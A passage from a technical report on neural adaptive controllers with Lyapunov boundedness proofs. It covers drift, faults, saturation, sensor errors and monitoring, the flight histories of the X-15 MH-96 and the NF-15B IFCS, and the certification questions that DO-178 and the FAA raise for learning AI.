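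Lowering the learning rate during operation also needs a check, even though it seems cautious. V contains the weight error divided by γ, so V rises when γ falls. If the weight error in the running example is 5 when the deployer lowers γ from 100 to 30, the range of states the proof covers shrinks from |x| ≤ 0.87 to |x| ≤ 0.41.

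## What happens when the plant drifts or breaks?

The Lyapunov proof treats the ideal weights as constants. Real plants wear, foul and ice up, so W\* moves, and it can jump when a part fails. The proof used constancy in a single step, dW̃/dt = −dŴ/dt. With a moving W\*, that step becomes

dW̃/dt = dW\*/dt − dŴ/dt,

and dV/dt gains the term W̃(dW\*/dt)/γ.

### Drift within the assumed range

Suppose W\* moves at a rate of at most w. Leakage contributes −(σ/2)W̃² to dV/dt, and the designer can use half of that to absorb the new term:

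W̃(dW\*/dt)/γ ≤ (σ/4)W̃² + w²/(γ²σ)

The inequality dV/dt ≤ −αV + β then survives with

α = min(k, σγ/2) and β = δ²/(2k) + σW_max²/2 + w²/(γ²σ),

where W_max is the largest size that W\* can reach. In the running example, let the push vary within ±5, with k = 2, σ = 0.01 and δ = 0.2 as before. The last column shows the largest error, without a disturbance, when the push follows 5 sin(wt/5), or stays at 5 in the first row.

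| γ | Drift rate w (per second) | Proven bound | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.1 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1 | 6.7 | 0.11 |

The original proof gave 0.52 for the first row. The new figure is higher because the new proof sets aside half the leakage for drift even when the plant doesn't drift. In the last row, the bound again exceeds 2.6, the limit with the network switched off.

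Drift's share of b² falls with the cube of γ while γ is below 400. A drifting plant therefore needs a controller that learns fast, but delays in the loop limit how fast it can learn.

If projection keeps Ŵ within ±5 and there is no leakage, the weight error is at most 10 and drift adds a term of at most 10w/γ. With γ = 100, the bound is 1.0 without drift and 1.4 at a drift rate of 10, so projection gives a better guarantee than leakage only when drift is fast.

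Some designs avoid using the rate at which W\* changes in the proof. In congelation of variables, V measures the distance from Ŵ to a fixed number ℓ in the range of W\*, and the proof treats the remainder W\*(t) − ℓ as a disturbance. *Robust Adaptive Prescribed-Time Control for Parameter-Varying Nonlinear Systems* (2022) uses this method partly because the derivative of W\* may not exist. If the push moves between 3 and 7, choosing ℓ = 5 raises δ from 0.2 to 2.2, and the bound is 1.6 however fast the push changes. The drift formula gives a smaller bound only for rates below about 6.

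The method works best when the unknown term goes to zero as the state does. For example, if dx/dt = w\*(t)x + u, with w\* anywhere between 0 and 2 and no disturbance, choosing ℓ = 1 leaves a remainder of at most |x|. Feedback with k = 2 outweighs that remainder, so x goes to zero however fast w\* varies. Even so, *Adaptive Control with Guaranteed Transient Behavior and Zero Steady-State Error* (2022) described meaningful results for fast-varying parameters as still limited.

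A controller could also learn the drift itself. Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Delay-Enabled Adaptive Learning of Time-Varying Parameters*, add one state, v̂, to a standard estimator. For the constant-push plant, their law becomes

dŴ/dt = −Γ(x̂ − x) + v̂

τ dv̂/dt = −v̂ + [Ŵ(t) − Ŵ(t − h)]/h.

Here x̂ is the predicted state, and v̂ is an estimate of the drift rate, computed by comparing the present weight with its value h seconds earlier. The estimation error then depends on how fast the drift rate changes, so the estimator learns a steady drift exactly.

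The theorem requires persistent excitation. It covers only the estimator, so a designer who feeds Ŵ back into the command needs another proof. The filter also can't be arbitrarily fast. If the prediction's correction gain is 2 and h is very short, the estimator is stable only for τ above 0.5 s. The theorem's error bound always exceeds τ times the largest second derivative of W\*.

### Drift that leaves the assumed range

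Now let the push rise steadily by 1 per second from 5, after the controller has settled at γ = 100. Without a disturbance, the error soon follows

x(t) ≈ W\*(t)/102 + 0.01.

It passes the safety limit of 0.4 after about 35 seconds, when the push is near 40. The learning works as designed, but leakage causes a steady error of about σW\*, which grows with the push. No fixed ultimate bound exists, because β contains W_max² and W_max has no limit.

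Without leakage or projection, the error x would stay at w/γ = 0.01. Projection with a limit of 10 also keeps it there for five seconds. Then the weight stops at its limit, only the fixed feedback opposes further growth, and x passes 0.4 about 1.2 seconds later. It then climbs by about 0.5 per second, about fifty times as fast as with leakage.

A limit of 50 would delay the trouble by 40 seconds but weaken the proof's guarantee. *Adaptive Control with Rate-Limited Integral Action for Systems with Matched, Time-Varying Uncertainties* (2025) notes that the bound can be small if projection confines the parameters tightly around their true values, which depends on how well the designer knows those values. If the plant drifts, the projection region must cover every value the parameters may take.

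### Sudden faults

A fault that instantly moves W\* by J raises √V by up to J/√(2γ). If a fault doubles the push from 5 to 10 after the running example has settled, V rises from 0.001 to 0.13, and x peaks at 0.49 after 0.15 seconds before settling at 0.10. A jump of up to about 4 would have kept x within 0.4.

Under the theorem, each fault counts as a new starting time. The guarantee of staying within the ultimate bound stops at the fault and resumes once the arrival time T has passed again. UUB therefore allows a new transient after every fault, and a certifier has to check the size of each one separately.

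The effect of a repeating fault depends on its timing. Suppose an intermittent fault flips the push between −5 and 5. If the flips are several seconds apart, each causes a peak of 0.83. If they come every 0.31 seconds, in step with the loop's own oscillation, x swings to 2.1. With learning switched off, the same flips would move x by only 0.76. Learning makes the swing larger because the network keeps correcting for a push that has just reversed.

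Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, derive a condition for plants that switch between modes while a controller adapts. The average time between switches must satisfy

τ_a > ln ν/(λ − Lρ).

When adaptation is frozen, the Lyapunov function V decays at a rate of at least λ in each mode, and a switch between modes can multiply V by at most ν. Adaptation at a speed of up to ρ reduces the guaranteed decay rate by Lρ, so switches must be further apart when the controller adapts faster. For a simulated plant without adaptation, the formula required 1.30 seconds between switches, and the simulation became unstable below about 1.2 seconds. If adaptation halved the decay rate, the formula would require 2.6 seconds.

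The theorem assumes that there is no disturbance or constant push and that the adapting parameters stay in a bounded set. Adaptation can therefore only reduce stability in that setting, whereas in the running example it cancels the push. A designer can also enforce a minimum time between the controller's own switches, for example with hysteresis, but cannot enforce one between faults.

Other results assume a limit on the total amount of change. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) gives a special form of Kreisselmeier's 1986 condition for discrete-time linear plants that would be stable if frozen at any moment. The total change in the plant over a window of T steps may grow no faster than √T, apart from a small extra perturbation. Four times as many faults of equal size therefore require a window sixteen times as long.

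The theorem in *Memory Augmented Neural Network Adaptive Controllers* (Muthirayan and Khargonekar, 2019) limits the number of faults. It allows the ideal weights to jump by up to a known amount, but fewer than √γ times, where γ is the learning rate. The simulations use γ = 10, which allows at most three faults over the controller's whole life.

### Networks designed for faults

Muthirayan and Khargonekar give the network an external memory that stores its hidden layer's output. The controller reads the memory and adds it to the hidden layer's current output. A companion paper, *Memory Augmented Neural Network Adaptive Controller for Strict Feedback Nonlinear Systems*, explains that this should help after moderate changes, when what the network had learned is still roughly right.

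Tests on a model of a Boeing 747 with two abrupt changes in its unknown dynamics compared a controller whose neural network had a memory with one using an ordinary network with the same number of parameters. Memory cut the peak error in angle of attack from 0.51° to 0.38° in one case and from 0.70° to 0.47° in another. The settling time fell from 5.9 to 3.5 seconds in the first case and from 5.4 to 4.1 seconds in the second.

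Part of this improvement may be faster learning. With one memory vector, as in these simulations, the memory settles at 0.75 times the hidden layer's output, so a change in an output weight has 1.75 times its usual effect on the command. When Muthirayan and Khargonekar removed the term that causes this, the controller did no better than one without memory. A comparison with an ordinary network at a higher learning rate would show how much of the improvement comes from faster learning. The simulations don't test the stability guarantee, because they set the leakage and an extra robust term to zero, and the theorem needs both.

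Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh (2025), in *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks*, start with a network trained offline on simulated actuator faults, then adapt only one of its layers in operation. To choose the layer, they simulate unfamiliar faults and add small random changes to each layer's weights. They pick the layer for which these changes lower the average tracking error most, or raise it least. Leakage restrains that layer's weights, and the proof establishes uniform ultimate boundedness.

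The test case is a simulated spacecraft with four reaction wheels. One wheel loses 50% of its effectiveness between 10 and 25 seconds, and another loses 75% between 20 and 50 seconds. Adapting the fourth of six layers gave a smaller error than adapting the first, the fifth or none. However, the proof assumes one constant set of ideal weights for the whole run, although the plant changes four times. Anything those weights cannot represent must be counted as approximation error, so the ultimate bound must cover the worst mismatch.

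Taheri and colleagues also gave the controller estimates of the damage. An estimated loss of 40% for the first wheel improved tracking, but an estimate of 45% for the second, whose true loss was 75%, made it worse. Both estimates were accurate enough for the theorem to give a smaller error bound. The results are consistent with the theorem because a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error, but a deployer could easily assume it does.

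### Forgetting

A network that adapts to a new condition may lose what it learned about the old one. Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. If it happens, the plant goes through a new transient each time it returns to an earlier condition.

Leakage does not protect old knowledge, since it pulls all weights towards zero whether or not they will be useful again. Ganie and Jagannathan (2024), in *Continual online learning-based optimal tracking control of nonlinear strict-feedback systems*, add a second pull towards the weights learned on the previous task:

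−λΩ(Ŵ − Ŵ_old)

Ω is larger for weights that strongly affected the Bellman error on that task, so the penalty makes those weights change less. The design remains UUB, but Ganie and Jagannathan point out that the penalty enlarges the error bound.

In the running example, the penalty also raises the steady error, from 0.10 to 0.14 if the old weight is 5, the push is now 10 and λΩ equals the leakage of 0.01. It preserves almost nothing, because the two conditions need different values of the same weight. A larger network could store the two values in different weights. Ganie and Jagannathan expect the clearest benefit on a new task when the tasks share information.

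In a simulation, a drone flew a straight line, then a helix, then the line again. Its controller had lower error and cost than a method from the recent literature, but the two methods differ in more than the penalty, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect. The drone stayed the same throughout, so the simulation tests a change of task but not a change in the plant.

### When the command stops working

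An adaptive Lyapunov proof covers damage that changes only the unknown function f, as long as the new ideal weights stay within the assumed range. Jacklin argues that a Lyapunov proof can't establish stability after any damage that changes the plant's model. This is too pessimistic for damage that changes only f, but correct for damage that changes how the command acts on the plant.

If the actuator in the running example loses half its effect, the network has to learn a weight of 10 to cancel a push of 5. It does so with a peak error of 0.38, and the loop remains stable. If the effect reverses, for example because a technician swapped two wires, every correction makes the error worse. With γ = 100, the error then grows about 40,000-fold every second, compared with about sevenfold without learning.

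Taheri and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every actuator keeps some positive effectiveness. When the sign of the control effect is unknown, designers can use a Nussbaum function, which swings between ever larger positive and negative values so the controller tries both directions. *Adaptive Control with Global Exponential Stability for Parameter-Varying Nonlinear Systems* (2022) combines a Nussbaum function with congelation of variables to handle a control effect that varies over time. The controller may first send commands in the wrong direction. Proofs that use Nussbaum functions also usually assume that the sign never changes during operation.

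Actuator limits can make it impossible for any controller to recover the plant. If dx/dt = x + u and the command u cannot exceed 5 in magnitude, no controller can bring x back down once it is above 5. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) therefore proves boundedness only from a limited set of starting states. *Model Reference Adaptive Control of Systems with Gain Scheduled Reference Models* (2014) likewise requires the initial state and parameter errors to be small enough if the plant is unstable without control, but not if it is stable.

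Saturation also causes the controller to learn the wrong weight. Suppose the actuator in the running example can deliver at most 8, and the push rises from 5 to 9 for ten seconds. The state x climbs to about 10, and the weight climbs past 900 because the update law responds to the error as if the push had been underestimated. After the push returns to 5, the actuator stays at full strength for more than four seconds and drives x down to −2.8. Freezing the weight whenever the command reaches its limit reduces the undershoot to about 0.25. The 2019 flight-control design instead includes the effect of saturation in a signal that its update laws use.

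### When the measurements are wrong

If the sensor in the running example has a constant bias of 0.5, the measured state obeys the same equations as the true state did before, so the controller brings the reading to 0.05 and the weight converges as usual. The theorem still holds for the reading, but the true state is then −0.45, outside the safety limit.

A stuck sensor is worse. If it freezes at its normal value of 0.049, the command stays constant and a disturbance of 0.2 carries the plant past 0.4 in under two seconds. If it freezes at 0.1, the network keeps adjusting for an error it can't reduce. The weight climbs towards 10, which is twice the push, and the state ends up falling by about 5 per second.

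Stored data can keep the network's estimate wrong after the sensor has recovered. Suppose a concurrent-learning controller, with γ = 100, γ_c = 1 and no leakage, has stored 100 measurements of a push of 5. If a fault doubles the push, the stored points keep pulling the weight back toward 5, and x settles at 1.67. In a healthy plant, a single stored point that is wrong by 500 causes an equally large error. The deployer therefore has to discard old data after a fault and screen each new point before storing it.

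### What a monitor can detect

Jacklin suggests software that checks, during operation, whether the conditions for successful adaptation still hold and whether the aircraft is beyond the controller's authority. The theorem provides one such test: if the error is above the ultimate bound after the arrival time, at least one assumption must be false. But this test can be slow. In the example with the rising push, x reaches the original bound of 0.52 after about 47 seconds, 12 seconds after it breaks the safety limit.

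Other signals can give earlier warning:

| Change | What the tracking error shows | More informative signal |
|---|---|---|
| Push rises by 1 per second | An increase of 0.01 per second | The weight, which passes an assumed limit of 10 after about 5 seconds |
| Sudden jump in the push | A peak after 0.15 seconds | Measured dx/dt − u, at the next sample or two |
| Saturated actuator | Growing error | Difference between requested and delivered command |
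| Reversed control effect | Very fast growth | Whether dx/dt moves in the expected direction when u changes |
| Biased sensor | Nothing unusual | A second, independent sensor |
| Outdated stored data | A steady offset | Disagreement between new and stored measurements of the push |

Each signal has a weakness. Karafyllis and Krstic warn that leakage makes the weight an unreliable estimate of the true parameter. Here the weight is only 2% too low in steady operation, but it overshoots to 8 at start-up, so an alarm has to allow for the overshoot. At 50 samples a second, sensor noise of ±0.001 can cause an error of 0.1 in the measured push, which would hide slow drift but not a jump of 5. The monitor may miss a reversed actuator while the command is constant, so it may need a small test signal.

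Jacklin also describes NASA's Confidence Tool, which uses a Bayesian method to assess how well a network's weights have converged. It could show that learning has become erratic, but it would not detect the biased sensor, because the weights converge just as well on false readings.

Whether to freeze the weights depends on which assumption has failed. Freezing protects the network from a faulty sensor, but it is the wrong response when the plant really drifts. In the example with the rising push, if a monitor froze the weight at 10, x would pass 0.4 about one second later. With learning left on, x would take another 30 seconds to get there.

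## What happened when adaptive controllers ran in real plants?

In December 1961, NASA began flying an adaptive controller on the third X-15, a crewed rocket plane that a B-52 bomber released at 45,000 feet. The controller, Honeywell's MH-96, adjusted one gain each for pitch, roll and yaw. It had no neural network and no Lyapunov proof, but its adjustment rule had worked in earlier tests on jet fighters.

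Hovakimyan traces the interest in adaptive controllers to the early 1950s, when designers found that fixed gains could not cover a wide range of speeds and altitudes. The X-15 was an extreme case because its control surfaces had almost no effect at the top of a flight, where there is hardly any air, and became effective again within minutes as it descended.

### The self-adjusting gains of the MH-96

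The MH-96 kept each gain as high as it could without making the aircraft oscillate. In the reconstruction by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, the signal that changes the gain is

y = |G_f δ_ad| − k_set.

Here δ_ad is the controller's output, G_f is a filter that passes only the frequencies where instability would first appear, and k_set is a fixed threshold. The gain falls when the oscillation exceeds the threshold and rises otherwise. In the running example, with learning switched off and a 0.05 s delay in the loop, such a rule would raise the feedback gain k to about 31. If the command then became twice as effective, the loop would be unstable until the rule had halved k.

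The MH-96 flew 65 times and reached 354,200 feet. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that the benefit was clearest during re-entry, when the high gain damped oscillations before the air loads built up. On the other two X-15s, which had fixed gains, the oscillations often lasted into the rapid deceleration. The MH-96 also handled changes to the aircraft, including a half-inch experimental coating on one side of the tail.

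However, the gain was often far from its intended value. Slack in the mechanical controls hid the small oscillations that the rule depended on, so the gain could stay at its maximum for too long during re-entry. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own commands could push it too low.

On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. In one, a modest pitch command at too high a gain required the actuators to move faster than their limit of 26 degrees per second. Large, slow signals then saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation, so the gain rose further when it should have fallen. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, and pitch was using all their movement, leaving none for roll. A proof that assumed unlimited actuators, like the one for the running example, would not have covered this failure.

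### The loss of the X-15-3

Major Michael Adams died on the aircraft's 65th flight, on 15 November 1967. The times below come from Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

| Time after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 00 s | Arcing in an experiment's motor starts to disturb the electrical system, for nearly three minutes |
| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
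| 1 min 33 s | A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre begins; it exceeds the specified bank angles, and the nose starts drifting to the right |
| 2 min 58 s | Adams switches to direct control of the small rockets that turn the aircraft in thin air, but leaves the MH-96 engaged |
| 3 min 54 s | Adams reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
| 4 min 30 s | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and swings the control surfaces at their maximum rate |
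| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft starts to break up |

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing set off the accident, and they fault management for not requiring environmental tests of the experiment. They also think an early abort would very likely have saved the flight. Ground control had clear signs of malfunction but still told Adams that he was in good shape. Adams apparently responded to the main attitude display as if it were in the other of its two modes.

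The MH-96 was one of several contributors to the loss of control, but Barshi and colleagues hold its limit cycle directly responsible for the breakup. Disengaging the MH-96 when Adams switched to manual control would probably have prevented the oscillation. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also describes electrical, control and instrument failures that affected both the aircraft and the pilot's decisions. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the accident the only one in aerospace to kill a crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

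The flight record alone could not show whether the MH-96 was safe. Its first 64 flights had no fatal accident, which rules out, at 95% confidence, only a fatal accident rate above about 4.6% per flight. The later accident also does not show that fixed gains were safer. The three X-15s made 199 flights with one fatal accident, and if every flight had carried the same risk, that accident would have had about a one-in-three chance of happening on the X-15-3. The case against the MH-96 rests on the mechanism, which engineers had already seen on earlier flights.

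### Would a controller with a stability proof have coped?

Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight first with a reconstructed MH-96 and then with a modern adaptive controller. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface after 80 seconds. With the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted off heading, paused at about 15 degrees and went into a spin, and the controller's gains entered a limit cycle, much as in 1967.

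The replacement adds an adaptive command to a fixed-gain baseline controller, which is scheduled over ten points along the planned trajectory. Before learning from the tracking error, it subtracts the part caused by actuator saturation. The parameters adapt freely up to a preset size, and a form of leakage pulls them back if they exceed it. In the simulation, this controller completed the manoeuvre after the same failure, although the control surfaces spent long periods at or near their limits.

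The simulation is not enough to support Dydek and colleagues' claim that with a controller of this kind all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights "would have been performed safely, without incident". The 80% loss is a guess at what the electrical fault did, chosen to produce similar behaviour. A simple autopilot replaces the pilot and follows the planned trajectory, so it cannot misread a display. The simulation also did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin.

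The improvement is also hard to credit to the proof, because the new controller measures more of the aircraft's motion than the MH-96 did, accounts for coupling between the axes and adds integral feedback. A run with only the fixed baseline would have shown how much the adaptation contributed. The stability analysis linearises the aircraft's dynamics around the desired trajectory, so it provides little evidence about a Mach 5 spin. At best, the simulation suggests that the new controller might have prevented the spin.

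A later version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), presents the reanalysis as an examination of "how and what if" scenarios, which better describes what a simulation can offer.

### A neural network on the F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System was much closer to the controllers in the theorems. It flew on a heavily modified F-15B with canards, two extra control surfaces ahead of the wing. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes three small networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, with 23 weights in all. Each network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, so it is linear in the weights, as the proof requires.

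The update law used error-scaled leakage, a dead zone and limits on the weights. Engineers set the dead zones at 120% of the errors seen in failure-free simulations of moderately aggressive manoeuvres. The controller updated the weights every 0.0125 s. A separate research computer ran the networks, while limits and safety monitors stayed in the flight-critical computers.

For the first tests, software froze the left stabilator, one of the two horizontal tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. With this failure, pulling or pushing the stick produced more roll than pitch. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 for excellent to 10 for loss of control. Without a failure, both rated fine tracking a 2.

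| Stabilator position, relative to trim | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −2° | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −4° | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The network helped Pilot A most in the −2° case. The aircraft responded faster in pitch, and unwanted roll fell by about 30% near its natural frequency. Pilot A said the aircraft felt more like the undamaged one. One of the network's pitch weights reached its limit, so a wider limit might have improved tracking further.

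Pilot B gave two ratings of 7 because of pilot-induced oscillations in roll, in which the pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft's motion and sustain the oscillation. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the problem mainly to one weight, which fed roll commands into the pitch controller. The weight reduced unwanted pitching but gave the aircraft an unusual, delayed roll response.

Another weight, in the roll network, could have corrected that response. Changing it from its value of −0.15 in the −2° flight to −0.5 restored normal behaviour in a linear model. In flight the weight hardly moved, because the roll errors stayed within the dead zone, where errors don't trigger learning, even during the oscillation, when the pilot was struggling to control the roll. A smaller dead zone might have helped, but it would also have made the network more sensitive to small errors.

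Simulation had given limited warning. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues had simulated canard failures on the same type of aircraft and found that the network reduced some of the initial transients. They concluded that it should not affect handling afterwards. Their study covered a different failure and used short test inputs in pitch, so the flights do not directly contradict it, but they do show that testing one axis with preset inputs is a poor substitute for testing with a pilot doing a demanding task.

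### Better margins, but weights that kept moving

A second set of tests made the aircraft less stable in pitch by changing how the canards responded to the angle of attack. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* mentions an accident of this sort in 1984, when an aircraft crashed after its wing-sweep angle changed without a matching transfer of fuel.

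The table converts the published gain margins into the percentage by which the loop gain could fall before the aircraft became unstable. The phase margin is the extra phase lag the loop could tolerate. A canard setting of 1 is normal, and more negative values are more destabilising.

| Canard setting | Gain could fall by, network off | Gain could fall by, network on | Phase margin, network off | Phase margin, network on |
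|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 7% | Not yet flown | 12° | Not yet flown |

This is the strongest evidence in the F-15 programme that online learning can help after a failure. At −1.5, the network more than doubled the fall in gain that the aircraft could withstand. However, these margins were calculated with the network's weights frozen at their average over a test manoeuvre.

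The weights did not clearly settle, especially after the larger failures. When the pilot repeated a manoeuvre that swept through a range of stick frequencies, the weights changed again, and one reached its limit. The aircraft then followed its reference model more closely, but the loop gain had risen, which reduced the margin at high frequencies. A resonance also began to appear at about 15 radians per second. Bosworth warns that further increases could excite the aircraft's structure.

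All of this is consistent with uniform ultimate boundedness, which allows the weights to keep changing indefinitely within a bounded region. But the delay margin can change with them, and the network had no measurement of any stability margin to learn from. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, describes improvements to the neural network approach in a follow-on programme.

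### The pilot also adapts

The boundedness proof treats the reference as an external signal, but a pilot chooses it by watching what the aircraft does, which creates a second feedback loop around the controller's own.

Suppose that in the running example an operator wants x to be zero and adjusts the reference with a reaction time of 0.4 s:

dx_d/dt = −g x(t − 0.4)

The number g measures how forcefully the operator reacts. The controller adds dx_d/dt to its command, so the reference drops out of the error equation, and the ultimate bound of 0.52 on the tracking error holds whatever the operator does. Once that error is small, x follows x_d, and the loop through the operator is stable only if g is below π/(2 × 0.4), or about 3.9. At g = 5, the swings in x grow by about half every second. The tracking error still stays within its bound, because the plant is following a reference that itself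 swings too widely.

A slightly slower response can have the same effect. An operator with g = 3.5 is safe at first, but if changes in the controller add 0.06 s of delay to the plant's response, the limit drops to 3.4 and oscillations grow. Similarly, in the F-15 case, tracking errors were small but the pilot found the roll response hard to control.

Many boundedness theorems assume a bounded reference. With a pilot in the loop, that boundedness must be proved separately, and the Lyapunov function would have to include the pilot's reactions. Those reactions also change. Pilot A rated the frozen stabilator a 5 on the first encounter and a 3 on a later flight, without help from the network. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the pilot had unconsciously started moving the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll.

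That habit may also have affected what the network learned. Diagonal stick movements make pitch and roll vary together, so the network gets less information about their separate effects. This is another case of the excitation problem, but here the data are shaped by a pilot who is also learning.

Adaptation can also remove cues that pilots use. Extending the landing gear normally disturbs the aircraft's balance, which confirms that the lever has worked. The MH-96 compensated automatically, and NASA reports that pilots appreciated this but were uncomfortable without the familiar cue. During landing, pilots normally had to pull harder on the stick as the aircraft slowed, but with the MH-96 they had to push. NASA attributes this to the stick commanding rotation rates, not to the changing gains.

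Nguyen argues that adaptive control cannot mature until designers account for the human in the loop. Besides the F-15 oscillations, he cites landing mishaps with the Predator B, a remotely piloted aircraft, to warn about delayed human responses and poor situational awareness.

### Tailless aircraft, guided bombs and drones

Neural adaptive control had an early success on the X-36, a remotely piloted, tailless fighter built at 28% scale. In December 1998, Boeing and the US Air Force flew it twice with a neural network that compensated for simulated failures of control surfaces. The flights showed that the method could work on a real aircraft, but two flights provide little evidence about rare failures.

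Boeing also flight-tested adaptive autopilots on JDAM weapons, ordinary bombs fitted with a guidance kit and movable tail fins, and later put the technology into production. Adaptation suits this product because bombs of different shapes can share much of the same autopilot. The conditions are also unusually favourable to the theory, because there is no pilot in the loop and each controller runs only once and briefly. A short run leaves little time for parameter drift; in the earlier example, the adaptive weight reached only about 8 in the first minute. Success in guided bombs is therefore weak evidence about a controller that has to run for months.

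In 2022, researchers at the California Institute of Technology published Neural-Fly, a drone controller that they tested in a wind tunnel at wind speeds of up to 12.1 m/s. They trained a deep network beforehand on 12 minutes of flight data. In flight, the controller changes only the coefficients that combine the network's outputs, so the part that learns online is linear in its weights. The university reported that Neural-Fly's tracking error was roughly 25% to 40% of that of comparable adaptive controllers without deep networks.

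In the 2025 outdoor flights, the residual network and the transformer went further by adapting every layer online, but the controllers could not be compared in identical wind. All three designs have boundedness results, but good tracking on a flight of a few minutes does not show how the weights behave over a long service life.

### Patients, factories and reactors

Bailey, Haddad and colleagues tested neural adaptive controllers during surgery. The controllers adjusted the infusion of an anaesthetic using the bispectral index, a number calculated from the patient's brain waves. This is a demanding application for the theory because patients differ widely, the drug acts after a delay, and surgical equipment can corrupt the measurement. The controller also cannot remove a drug it has already given, so its command cannot go below zero.

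An anaesthetist can take over during such a trial to protect the patient, so a good outcome does not show what the controller would have done alone. Small trials also provide little evidence about rare harm. Twenty operations without a serious incident would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an incident rate as high as 14%.

Adaptive control without neural networks has a long commercial history in process industries. The Swedish company ASEA, for example, was selling a self-tuning industrial regulator in the early 1980s. There is much less public evidence on neural controllers that keep learning under a Lyapunov proof. The field data for the greenhouse controller described earlier are proprietary, and the rocket-pressure experiments took place on a test stand.

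The published evidence for online-learning neural controllers with boundedness proofs in nuclear power plants appears to come entirely from simulations. There seems to be no public operating record that could be used to estimate how often such a controller would fail in a working power reactor. The earlier spacecraft, Boeing 747 and car-following examples were also simulations. In each, the researchers wrote the plant's equations themselves, so the tests could include only the faults and delays they had thought to add.

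## What do regulators ask for beyond the proof?

Aviation authorities approve flight software largely by examining how the manufacturer specified, wrote and tested it. The US standard, DO-178, calls for requirements, a verification plan and test cases with pass and fail criteria. The manufacturer should define the tests before writing any code. Jacklin listed 25 items of evidence from the version in force in 2008. He judged six harder to produce for an adaptive controller: the performance requirements, the detailed software requirements, the verification plan, the test cases, the development records and the overall plan for certification.

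A stability proof can help with some of these if the developer puts numbers into it. Suppose the developer can show that the push in the running example never exceeds 8. With the usual settings (γ = 100, k = 2, σ = 0.01, disturbance up to 0.2), the proof then gives a testable requirement that the error, starting from rest, never exceed 0.81. The exact solution of the equations meets this requirement, with a peak of 0.72. But if a computer updates the command 50 times a second and calculates each weight from the previous measurement, the error reaches 0.83. The program can fail this test because the theorem covers only continuous learning.

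Jacklin accepts the mathematics of Lyapunov theory but thinks it may never give the assurance that certification requires. He finds that the proofs lack a convergence rate and a stability margin. He also says that few engineers can follow them, and that an official may give little weight to an argument that only control theorists understand.

He also expects trouble with redundancy. DO-178 favours two systems that calculate the same answer by different methods, so that a disagreement reveals a fault, but learning controllers can disagree even when neither is faulty. In the two-weight plant held at x = 1, controllers with and without leakage learned different weights, but both predicted the correct push there. When the plant moved to x = −1, they at first predicted 0 and −2.1, while the correct push was 1. Comparing their predictions would raise an alarm although both programs were working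 as designed.

### Learned AI and learning AI

In 2018 Nguyen reported that no adaptive flight control software had been certified for commercial airspace. As of late 2026, there appears to be no public record of such a certification since. His statement does not cover gain-scheduled controllers, which are common, or military products such as guided bombs.

In its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing. A manufacturer can test a learned network, get that version approved, and return later with the next one. A learning controller has no fixed version to approve, so the FAA concludes that assurance must address the learning itself. It adds that learning systems may need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring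 or recurrent certification.

A UUB theorem is evidence about the learning itself because, while its assumptions hold, it covers every sequence of weights that the update law can produce. Testing a single version cannot do this. But the FAA is also concerned about systems that learn information that is inaccurate or does not generalize, and a bound on the tracking error does not rule that out.

The FAA gives low priority to AI that keeps learning in operation. In 2024 it expected assurance for such systems to stay at the discovery stage for more than three years, until at least mid-2027. It estimated then that methods for highly critical learned AI, which is fixed after training, might be ready in three to five years. The industry standard in its timetable covers only learned AI, and no later FAA document appears to offer a route for controllers that learn in flight. In the meantime, the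 agency suggests gaining experience on experimental aircraft and small drones, where society accepts more risk.

One compromise is to record data in service, retrain the network on the ground and have each new version approved. That would deal with gradual wear, but it would not help a pilot whose tail surface has just jammed, the kind of emergency the F-15 controller was built for.

### What Europe's aviation agency covers so far

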